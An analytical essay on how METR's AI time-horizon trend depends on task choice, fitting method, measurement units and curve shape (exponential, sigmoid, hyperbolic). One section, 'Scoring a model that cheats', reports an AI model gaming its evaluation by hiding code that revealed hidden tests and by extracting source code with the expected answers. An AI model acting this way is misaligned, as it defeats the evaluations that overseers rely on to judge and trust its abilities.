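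METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. (The upper end is slightly higher in METR's January table.) The upper end is about 11 times the lower, a gap of three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Some samples contain few long tasks that the model fails, so they give little evidence of where its success rate drops below half. With 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

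Because an easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. If every logarithm rises by the same amount $s$, the slope changes by

$$\frac{s\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2} = 0,$$

since the deviations from the average date add up to zero. Their interval for the doubling time was only about 19% either way, while the intervals for single models were a factor of two. One consequence for readers is that two models' published intervals can overlap heavily even when the order of the models is fairly clear.

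The errors are only partly shared, though, as METR's January revision shows. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old task suite and 59 times on the new one. A fully shared error would have left that ratio unchanged, but the ratio grew by nearly two doublings, and the doubling time between the two models fell from 159 days to 109. The likely reason is that the estimate for a model with a horizon of a few minutes depends on the mix of tasks lasting minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 depends on tasks lasting hours, so changes to one group of tasks need not affect both estimates.

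METR and Epoch both fit their trends by unweighted least squares, which gives a model with a tight interval and a model with a wide one the same say. The alternative is to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,(\log h_i - a - b\,d_i)^2$$

with $w_i$ equal to one over the variance of each measurement. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 would have had about a third of the weight of the first GPT-4. On the new suite their intervals are equally wide on the logarithmic scale, and their weights would be the same. Kwa and colleagues tried weighted least squares and found that it made little difference. It isn't a neutral correction, however, because the newest models tend to have the widest intervals, so weighting by precision mutes exactly the points that would show a recent speed-up. Simple weights also ignore the shared errors, which would require the full pattern of correlations between models.

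### How revisions moved the points

METR's January 2026 update changed the tasks and the software that runs them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had task scores that differed by a statistically significant amount, and both scored higher with the old software. On the new tasks, three models scored almost the same with either version, and METR attributed most of the revision to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

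The regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March affected the slope more directly. METR (2026) explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that the original calculation penalised steep logistic curves and so made all of them slightly too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallow curve falls to 50% at too long a task length and overstates the horizon. Weak models' horizons were understated because most tasks are longer than those horizons. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and changed earlier ones less.

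The same note tried other reasonable treatments on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon:

| Treatment | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Noise adjustment, public tasks left out | 5 h 20 min |

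Counting the short tasks as successes shortens Opus 4.6's estimated horizon, even though it improves the model's record. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted logistic curve, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks.

The noise adjustment addresses a selection effect much like the one in the frontier series. The note's author found that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates. To estimate the effect, the author added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and the author couldn't rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

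The author judged that reasonable variations mostly leave models inside their existing intervals, and that task selection is still the largest source of uncertainty. But most of these treatments lower the newest horizons and barely change the old ones, so the errors don't cancel in the slope. With January's figure for o3, growth from o3 to Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of about 115 days under the standard estimate and about 154 days under the noise-adjusted one.

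### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of detected cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such runs:

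| Cheating attempts count as | Horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each row reflects a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Scoring the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, and scoring them as successes assumes that it could have. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the upper end of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

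The choice also determines whether Sol belongs in the frontier series. At 11.3 hours it falls just short of Opus 4.6 and sets no record, whereas at 71 hours it is far ahead of every model measured before. The doubling time from Claude Opus 4.5's January figure to the date of METR's report would be about 198 days with Sol's lowest estimate, 57 with the middle one and under 40 with the highest.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It thought Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to assess one model's risks, but an analyst who uses the same judgement to pick the 11.3-hour figure can't then count it as evidence that the trend is steady, because the judgement already relies partly on the trend.

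METR changed its tasks again in the autumn. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update on 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths double roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures for fits starting in 2023 and in 2024. A working week is well above the old suite's 16-hour limit, so joining the new horizons to the old ones will require measuring older models on the new tasks as well.

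## How the units of measurement affect the trend

Two analysts who agree on the start date and on the list of models can still disagree about whether progress is speeding up, because they measure it in different units. Suppose five AI models come out a year apart, each better than the one before, and three analysts score them:

| Year | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
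| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 40 |

Compared with scale A, scale B doubles every gap above 30 and scale C halves it. Progress is steady on A, speeds up after year 3 on B, and slows down after year 3 on C. All three scales rank the models in the same order, so if the tests only show which model is better, the data give no reason to prefer one scale over another.

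The same holds for smooth curves. If a score rises steadily, $y = a + bt$, and an analyst reports $z = g(y)$ instead, where $g$ preserves the order, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = b\,g'(y), \qquad \frac{d^2z}{dt^2} = b^2 g''(y).$$

Any bend in $g$ produces a bend in the trend, so a claim that progress has accelerated is justified only on a scale where equal gaps mean equal amounts of progress. A claim that something has doubled also requires a true zero, which minutes have and ECI points lack.

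### Straight lines in points, exponentials in minutes

On a linear axis, the ECI frontier looks like two straight lines with a bend in 2024, while METR's time horizons stay near zero for years and then rise steeply. This difference comes largely from the units. In Epoch's formula, a model's chance of success depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. METR's formula uses the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability, so the horizon in minutes is the exponential of something that behaves like an ECI score.

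Epoch estimates that the horizon doubles with about every 5 points on the index, so if the index rises by 15 points in a year, the horizon doubles three times, or grows eightfold. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, its plot is a straight line and the plot of horizons is an exponential curve. Both plots show the same progress. Someone who says AI is "on an exponential" is measuring progress in minutes, and could also describe the same models as making steady gains in points.

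### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They began with a variant of METR's fit in which all the AI models share one slope:

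$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that AI model $j$ completes a task that takes humans time $t$, and $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability. They then replaced $\log_2 t$ with $f(\log_2 t)$, where $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve built from polynomial pieces. They required only that $f$ never decrease, and fitted its shape to the data.

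The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for AI models is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

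A model's 50% horizon $h$ is the length at which $\alpha_j = \beta f(\log_2 h)$. If ability grows over time, the number of doublings per year is

$$\frac{d \log_2 h}{dt} = \frac{d\alpha/dt}{\beta\, f'(\log_2 h)},$$

so the horizon races ahead wherever $f$ is flat. Suppose ability grows at a constant rate that doubles the horizon every seven months on the straight parts of $f$, and suppose $f$ is a fifth as steep between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon would cross that stretch, nearly four doublings, in five and a half months instead of 27.

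A more flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian compared the curves on held-out data. They divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test set. Splitting by family prevents a curve from scoring well just because it was fitted to a near-copy of a test task.

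The comparison used four measures of accuracy. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, so an 80% prediction scores 0.04 if the AI model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The other two measures test the 50% and 80% horizons directly, with penalties for failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. With three ways of weighting the tasks, this gave 12 comparisons. The spline did better than the straight line in all 12, and so did a fuller version that also estimates a separate difficulty for each task. The straight line with a shared slope did better than METR's original method, which gives each AI model its own slope, in 11 of the 12.

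Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those from the GPT-4 era. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest models the three fits are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore matters for interpreting the trend's history but has almost no effect on the estimated horizon of a model released in 2026.

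The fuller version also gives every AI model an ability score that isn't measured in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian shifted and rescaled these scores to line up with the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. A high R² is easy to get when a series covers such a long range, but here the typical miss is only about 6% of the spread. The ability scores match METR's published horizons more closely than the horizons from the improved fit do.

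They explain that a straight-line fit estimates a model's ability from its results on every task, and one flat stretch has little effect on that estimate. METR's chart therefore shows ability well, but its labels in minutes are off in one region. If $f$ really bends, they argue, the plotted number shouldn't be called a time horizon, though it is still useful. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their fits never use release dates, so the pattern over time comes from the data.

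### What the flat stretch implies for 2024

Nguyen and Fithian did not test for a break in the trend, so any conclusion about 2024 is an inference from their results. Frontier models crossed the flat stretch at about that time. GPT-4o was still near its lower end in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well past its upper end by February 2025. Anyone who treated METR's minutes as a direct measure of capability should have expected a burst in 2024 even if ability had been rising steadily.

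The flat stretch doesn't explain away the break. A burst caused by it would have ended once horizons passed 30 minutes, but METR's horizons kept growing fast throughout 2025. METR's published figures also follow ability closely, with misses of 6% of the spread, and they show far slower growth between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than afterwards. Those misses are far too small to produce that contrast, so the ability scores must contain most of it too.

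The correction would, if anything, make the change of pace look sharper, because horizons read from the spline rise faster through the flat stretch than METR's do. A break in a trend measured in minutes can partly reflect the properties of tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes, so ability scores are a better measure of how much AI models improved. But using the scores this way assumes that equal steps in the log-odds of success are equal amounts of progress.

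### Mistimed easy tasks

The doubling time doesn't change if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, but it does if the error affects short tasks more than long ones. METR found a clear case of this when it repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bug reports from open-source software projects. The benchmark's annotators had sorted the tasks into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, instead of timing people. Kwa and colleagues took a middle value for each band, such as 3.9 minutes for the shortest and 120 minutes for the band from one to four hours.

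They checked these values with seven timed attempts on six tasks. Four tasks from the shortest band took people 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour band averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. Moving from the shortest band to the one-to-four-hour band is therefore almost five doublings on the annotators' scale but only two in measured time.

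The mistimed tasks shortened the horizons of weaker models much more than those of stronger ones:

| AI model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
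| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

In the nine months from Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and more than sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The fitted doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. On METR's tasks, it was 104 days for the comparable period in the paper's first version and 143 days in the later one. Kwa and colleagues attributed the steeper trend to underestimated times for the easy tasks. The pattern in the table matches this explanation, though seven attempts is a small check.

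The annotators' apparent errors may come mostly from picturing a different worker. They had to imagine an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, while METR's contractors were new to it. On a handful of METR's internal programming tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Familiarity probably saves a larger proportion of the time on short tasks, where reading the code takes up most of it, so the choice of worker probably affects the slope of the trend line as well as its height. If familiarity saved the same proportion on every task, only the height would change.

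The definition of success also affects the trend, because some of METR's tasks award partial marks. When Kwa and colleagues used these marks directly instead of converting them to a pass or a fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. They thought the resulting slope was probably too steep, because partial marks are more common on the longer tasks.

### Horizons relative to human reliability

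METR asks for the same success rate at every task length, although people also fail more often on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post from early 2026, proposed a different unit: the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than METR's human testers. With a logistic curve for each, this is where the curves cross:

$$\log_2 t^{*} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{AI}} - \alpha_{\text{human}}}{\beta_{\text{AI}} - \beta_{\text{human}}}$$

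GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the human testers, and it stayed ahead of them on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. If a model's horizon is defined as the longest task on which it beats the testers, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The difference comes mostly from the denominator, which is the gap in $\beta$ between AI models and people. People's reliability falls more slowly with task length ($\beta$ of 0.38) than that of AI models, and the gap has been narrowing. The horizon, where the two curves cross, was 440 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a $\beta$ of 0.58, and 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5, with a $\beta$ of 0.40. Opus 4.5's curve was slightly lower at the short end than those of earlier models, but its horizon was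 far longer because the formula divides by 0.02 instead of 0.20.

The post's author warned against taking the 444 billion literally and argued that such a quantity should follow a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The statistical comparison made before Opus 4.5's result came out favoured the hyperbola, with a weight of 0.99 out of 1. For METR's ordinary horizon, the same comparison slightly favoured the exponential, with a weight of 0.55. Both comparisons left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author found them sensitive to which models were included.

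The human success rates are the weakest part of this scale. METR considers them a poor benchmark because it gave its testers little incentive to finish long tasks. The fitted human curve gives testers a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If properly motivated people would manage 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9, slightly below the 39.4 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An assumption about untested people therefore reverses the order of the two models. The 1.9 months correctly describes this quantity, but it is mostly evidence of how fast two slopes converged.

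### Flat success curves

The steepness of the success curve also affects doubling times on a scale like METR's. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 AI models on text-based work from a US government catalogue of occupational tasks. Experienced workers rated the output on a nine-point scale and reported how long each task takes a person. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

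Success barely depended on length. A tenfold increase in task duration lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate of 60%. The same calculation on METR's data gives 1.08, a curve four times as steep. To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues added a term for the release date $R$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \delta R - |\beta|\log_{10} T$$

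Holding $p$ fixed and solving for the duration $T$ gives a doubling time of $|\beta|\log_{10}2\,/\,\delta$. Their data give 2.7 months, shorter than almost any estimate from METR's tasks. But on tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best AI models rose only from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the curve were as steep as METR's, the same gain in log-odds would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months.

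When a nearly flat curve shifts up slightly, the doubling time is extremely short even though almost no additional work is automated. Mertens and colleagues point this out and prefer to report success rates, on which the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They also checked whether measurement problems could explain their flat curve. Leaving METR's shortest tasks out of its data hardly changed its steep slope (0.99), and errors in the reported durations would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to flatten a curve as steep as METR's to a slope of 0.27. They think their curve is more likely flat because the work they studied is more varied and open-ended than METR's software tasks.

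This case lacks what Nguyen and Fithian call predictiveness, which requires that human time predict how hard a task is for AI. METR had the same problem when it tried its method on video-understanding tasks and found only a weak link between human time and AI success. The link is strong overall on METR's software tasks, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes violates a separate requirement, comparability. Comparability requires that a tenfold increase in human time mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

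### Whether any scale is the right one

METR's vertical axis drew objections as soon as the chart came out. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Davis (2025) argued that GPT-4's four-minute mark was arbitrary. They wrote that one could probably put together two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking humans 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. This is a strong objection to treating a single horizon as a general measure of what a model can do, but a weaker objection to the trend, which changes only if the mismatch between human time and difficulty varies from the old models to the new. SWE-bench Verified shows that the mismatch can vary in this way.

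A broader argument is that general AI capability has no single correct scale. Tests can rank AI models, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the analyst's formula. The ECI uses a logistic curve with the same basic shape for every benchmark, so on a benchmark of average sharpness, a rise from 50% to 73% counts for about as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Nobody has shown that those are equal amounts of capability. Scores may also rise faster because the AI models improved or because newer tests separate them more sharply, and the ECI can distinguish these explanations only by assuming the shape of the curve. If the ECI and METR's suite both moved towards long, multi-step problems just as companies began training models for such problems, the two could show the same acceleration without independently confirming it.

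Time horizons measured in minutes lead to odd conclusions when treated as amounts of capability. By METR's figures since its March 2026 correction, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has 719. Measured in minutes, the step between these two successive versions was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that. Taking logarithms avoids the problem, but it also turns exponential growth into steady growth. The exponential may also come from how long tasks take people. If the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, an AI model whose ability grows steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon.

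The best argument for measuring AI progress in human time is that it has a practical meaning that an index lacks. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a manager deciding whether to delegate a job knows roughly how long it takes. Kwa and colleagues wanted a unit that could compare GPT-2 with o1, which no single benchmark can do. They chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees typically start to generate economic value after about that long. Whether an AI model can complete half of all month-long software tasks does not depend on the axis used to plot the trend.

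That reply is convincing for questions about particular thresholds, but much less so for whether progress is speeding up, which has no answer until someone chooses a scale. Forecasts of when AI will reach a threshold also depend on the scale, because the forecaster has to choose the one on which the trend is straight. Nguyen and Fithian analysed a suite whose longest tasks take people about 30 hours, while a working month is 167 hours. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time on longer tasks. If the curve flattens again before 167 hours, AI models will reach the one-month mark sooner than a steady rise in ability on the present scale would imply, and if it steepens they will reach it later.

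## Exponential, superexponential and S-shaped curves

Analysts have fitted exponential curves, S-shaped curves and several kinds of superexponential curve to time horizons. The AI 2027 forecast is based on superexponential curves. In the table, $h$ is the horizon, $t$ is the release date, and the logarithms are natural.

| Shape | $\log h$ | Growth rate of $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | $a + bt$ | $b$, constant |
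| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | $b + 2ct$, rising by the same amount each year |
| Double exponential | $a + b\,e^{ct}$ | $bc\,e^{ct}$, itself growing exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | $a - q\log(t_1 - t)$ | $q/(t_1 - t)$, infinite at date $t_1$ |
| Sigmoid | $\log\gamma - \log\left(1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}\right)$ | $k(1 - h/\gamma)$, falling to zero at the ceiling $\gamma$ |

The doubling time at any moment is $\log 2$ divided by the growth rate.

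Each shape also corresponds to an assumption about what drives growth. An exponential results when the horizon grows at a rate proportional to its current length. A hyperbola results when it grows faster, at a rate proportional to $h^{1+1/q}$, as might happen if better AI models speed up work on their successors. A sigmoid results when some resource runs out and the horizon levels off at $\gamma$.

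The date $t_0$ is the sigmoid's inflection point, when the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten, and the horizon is half its ceiling. The curve has an inflection point only on a linear axis, because on a logarithmic axis it bends downward from the beginning as its doubling time lengthens.

### Why the curves agree at first

Far below its ceiling, a sigmoid is almost the same as the exponential $\gamma e^{k(t-t_0)}$. The exact relation is

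$$h = \gamma e^{k(t-t_0)}\left(1 - \frac{h}{\gamma}\right),$$

so the sigmoid's shortfall equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. METR's error bars for a single model are about a factor of two either way, which means the gap reaches the size of a typical error bar only at the inflection point. In practice the two are even harder to separate, because an analyst who fits an exponential to sigmoid data will get a slightly shallower line that splits the difference.

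Upward bends are just as easy to miss. Suppose growth rises steadily from two doublings a year to four over three years, which is a quadratic on the logarithmic scale. The best straight-line fit has three doublings a year and stays within about half a doubling of the curve, well inside the error bars. Over the next three years the quadratic adds 15 doublings and the line adds nine, and the two forecasts end up differing by a factor of about 90.

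Curves that fit real data about equally well can also give very different forecasts. LessWrong user gjm fitted several shapes to METR's time horizons in 2025, after the GPT-5 results came out. A double exponential looked almost identical to the exponential and had a similar error, but its forecast grew much faster. A sigmoid looked equally good and had a lower error, as expected given its extra parameters, but its forecast grew much more slowly.

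### METR's reasons for the exponential

Kwa and colleagues used an exponential because it fitted their 12 models well with only two parameters, but they also discussed three more flexible options. A double exponential can come arbitrarily close to an exponential, since $e^{ct}$ is nearly $1 + ct$ when $c$ is small, so it can never fit worse, and a better fit would be little evidence for it. Random-growth models that can diverge to infinity, such as one that the economist David Roodman applied to economic history, often have very large uncertainties. They wrote that while horizons show no sign of levelling off, nobody can really forecast whether a sigmoid's plateau will come, when it would start, or how long it would last.

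That last remark means only that 12 points can't settle whether growth will plateau, though it is sometimes read as a case against a plateau. Kwa and colleagues did not expect the exponential to last either. They thought limits on computing power would slow growth somewhat, and that automated AI research would probably speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. They also argued that the trend must eventually be faster than exponential if anyone builds artificial general intelligence. An AI that can do every task an expert human can do, at a given success rate, has an infinite horizon at that rate, so the curve would need a vertical asymptote at the date of its release.

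The argument is valid, but it depends on such a system arriving, and it doesn't show whether the bend has already begun. A curve could stay exponential for years and become superexponential only at the end.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

METR fits its trend by least squares on the logarithm of the time horizon, so predicting half of a model's true horizon adds as much to the total squared error for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Measuring errors in minutes gives a very different fit. Missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of a thousand then adds almost nothing to the total, while missing GPT-5's horizon by a quarter adds more than all the errors on models before 2024 combined.

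*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Valentin2026, reported a much smaller squared error for a hyperbola than for an exponential and suggested that readers consider shorter timelines. The result was false because the code fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. This favoured the hyperbola, since only that curve had been fitted to minimise the error being compared.

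In *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential*, gjm repeated the comparison, measuring error the same way for both curves. With error measured on the horizons themselves, the exponential's total error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's 0.209. With error measured on the logarithms of the horizons, the hyperbola again did much worse. Valentin2026 agreed and put a correction at the top of his post.

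His fits also show how unstable a hyperbola is. He tried several values of the exponent $q$, which controls how abruptly the curve shoots up, and each gave a different date for the infinite horizon:

| $q$ | Infinite horizon | Time from a one-month horizon to infinity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
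| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The date moves by about half a year for each step in $q$. The first two dates have passed, and AI models still have finite horizons.

The fit kept improving as $q$ rose to the values he preferred and beyond. He argued against very high values because exponents of this kind in physics are usually around 1, and he stopped at 3 because he wanted the curve to reach infinity within a few months of a one-month horizon. The fit improved because the hyperbola was approaching an exponential, the shape it was supposed to replace. If $q$ and the time left until $t_1$ increase in proportion, the growth rate $q/(t_1 - t)$ becomes nearly constant, as it is in an exponential.

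In the *Think Fast* comparison from June 2026, an exponential reached an R² of 0.87, a hyperbola 0.82 and a straight line 0.46. The straight line's much lower R² is strong evidence against linear growth. The difference between the exponential and the hyperbola is much weaker evidence, since one or two AI models can account for it in a short series.

### A sigmoid that turns in June 2025

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used a sigmoid to argue that growth may already have begun to slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

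$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $d$ is the release date. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27.4, against 339.9 for METR's exponential.

Those errors are in squared minutes. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid's parameters to make them small, while METR chose its line to make the errors in logarithms small, so the comparison has the same flaw as the one gjm corrected. Ge and colleagues acknowledged in their limitations section that the comparison "is not fair".

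Recalculating the fits shows how much of the gap comes from the mismatch. The middle row below gives the error for a new fit to METR's horizons for the same 15 models, and the other two errors are from Ge and colleagues.

| Curve | Unit of error in the fit | Mean squared error (minutes²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's exponential | logarithms | 340 |
| Exponential | minutes | about 75 |
| Sigmoid | minutes | 27 |

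When the exponential is fitted to the same target as the sigmoid, about 85% of the gap in fit disappears. The sigmoid still fits better, but it has three parameters instead of two.

More than nine tenths of the squared error of METR's exponential comes from four models, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which were released between April and November 2025. All four had longer horizons than the exponential predicted, yet Ge and colleagues used its large error to support a curve on which horizons soon stop growing.

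The sigmoid fits the late end of the series well but the early end badly. A refit with the inflection point fixed at 6 June 2025 puts the original GPT-4 at about 20 seconds, compared with the 5.4 minutes METR measured, and GPT-2 at less than a thousandth of a second, compared with two seconds. These errors are very large on a logarithmic scale but hardly affect an average of squared errors in minutes. Before it flattens, the refitted curve doubles about every three months, a pace that METR's data for 2019 to 2023 clearly contradict.

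Logarithms are preferable here because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. On the original task suite, the 95% interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A mean squared error of 27 means a typical miss of about five minutes, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the recent horizons. Measuring errors in minutes would make sense for someone who cared only about predicting the next model's horizon in hours and accepted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would contribute almost nothing. The fit would then depend on about ten models from 2024 and 2025.

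Ge and colleagues also wrote that METR had fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Kwa and colleagues report no such fit in the later version of their paper, and argue only that a plateau is unpredictable. Still, a fit on logarithms would probably give a distant inflection point. A sigmoid's slope always decreases on that scale, but METR's most recent points were above the straight trend line, so the best-fitting sigmoid would have a very high ceiling and be almost exponential over the range of the data.

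### The ceiling and the models that passed it

Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling, but one can be estimated from their inflection point in June 2025. The frontier was then between o3's 94 minutes in April and Grok 4's 109 minutes in July. If the inflection point is at half the ceiling, the ceiling is about 190 to 220 minutes. The refit gives about 215 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level. It came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit, and METR's estimate for it was 289 minutes on the original task suite. The refitted sigmoid gives about 170 minutes for Opus 4.5's release date. Adding Opus 4.5 without refitting would raise the curve's mean squared error from about 30 to about 900. METR had published the estimate in its January update, a week before the preprint. The estimate's wide interval includes the ceiling, so Opus 4.5 alone did not refute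 the sigmoid.

Later models exceeded the ceiling. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at just under 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling, and even the lowest of its alternative estimates was 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, was at least four times the ceiling. Part of this rise comes from METR's change of tasks, which lengthened the horizons of recent models by 7 to 55%, but raising the ceiling by 55% would bring it only to about five and a half hours.

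The exponential fitted since 2019 also did badly. Fitted to the same 15 models, it reaches about five hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already far exceeded that in February. Three months after the preprint, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the preprint's S-shaped forecast first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next model landed far off the curve. The runners-up were solar power forecasts that repeatedly predicted growth would level off, and United Nations birth rate projections that repeatedly predicted declines would ease.

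The essay's main point is that a trend's eventual flattening is no reason to expect it at the moment of analysis. For a trend that nobody understands, its author recommends Lindy's law, by which a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Under the usual mathematical version, a trend of age $A$ survives another $s$ years with probability

$$\frac{A}{A + s}.$$

Dating the trend from 2019, he gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The start date matters here too, because METR's faster trend is only about two years old, and the same formula gives it roughly an even chance of ending within the next two. Lindy's law is a sensible check on plateaus predicted from the shape of a curve, but it can't replace explaining what is driving progress.

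### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues did offer such an account. They suggested that progress comes from successive technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. The first is the base model, which improved as companies increased its size and training data. The second is reasoning, the training that makes a model work through a problem at length before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Their formula multiplies the two:

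$$h = \gamma_1\, h_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \gamma_2\, h_{\text{reasoning}})$$

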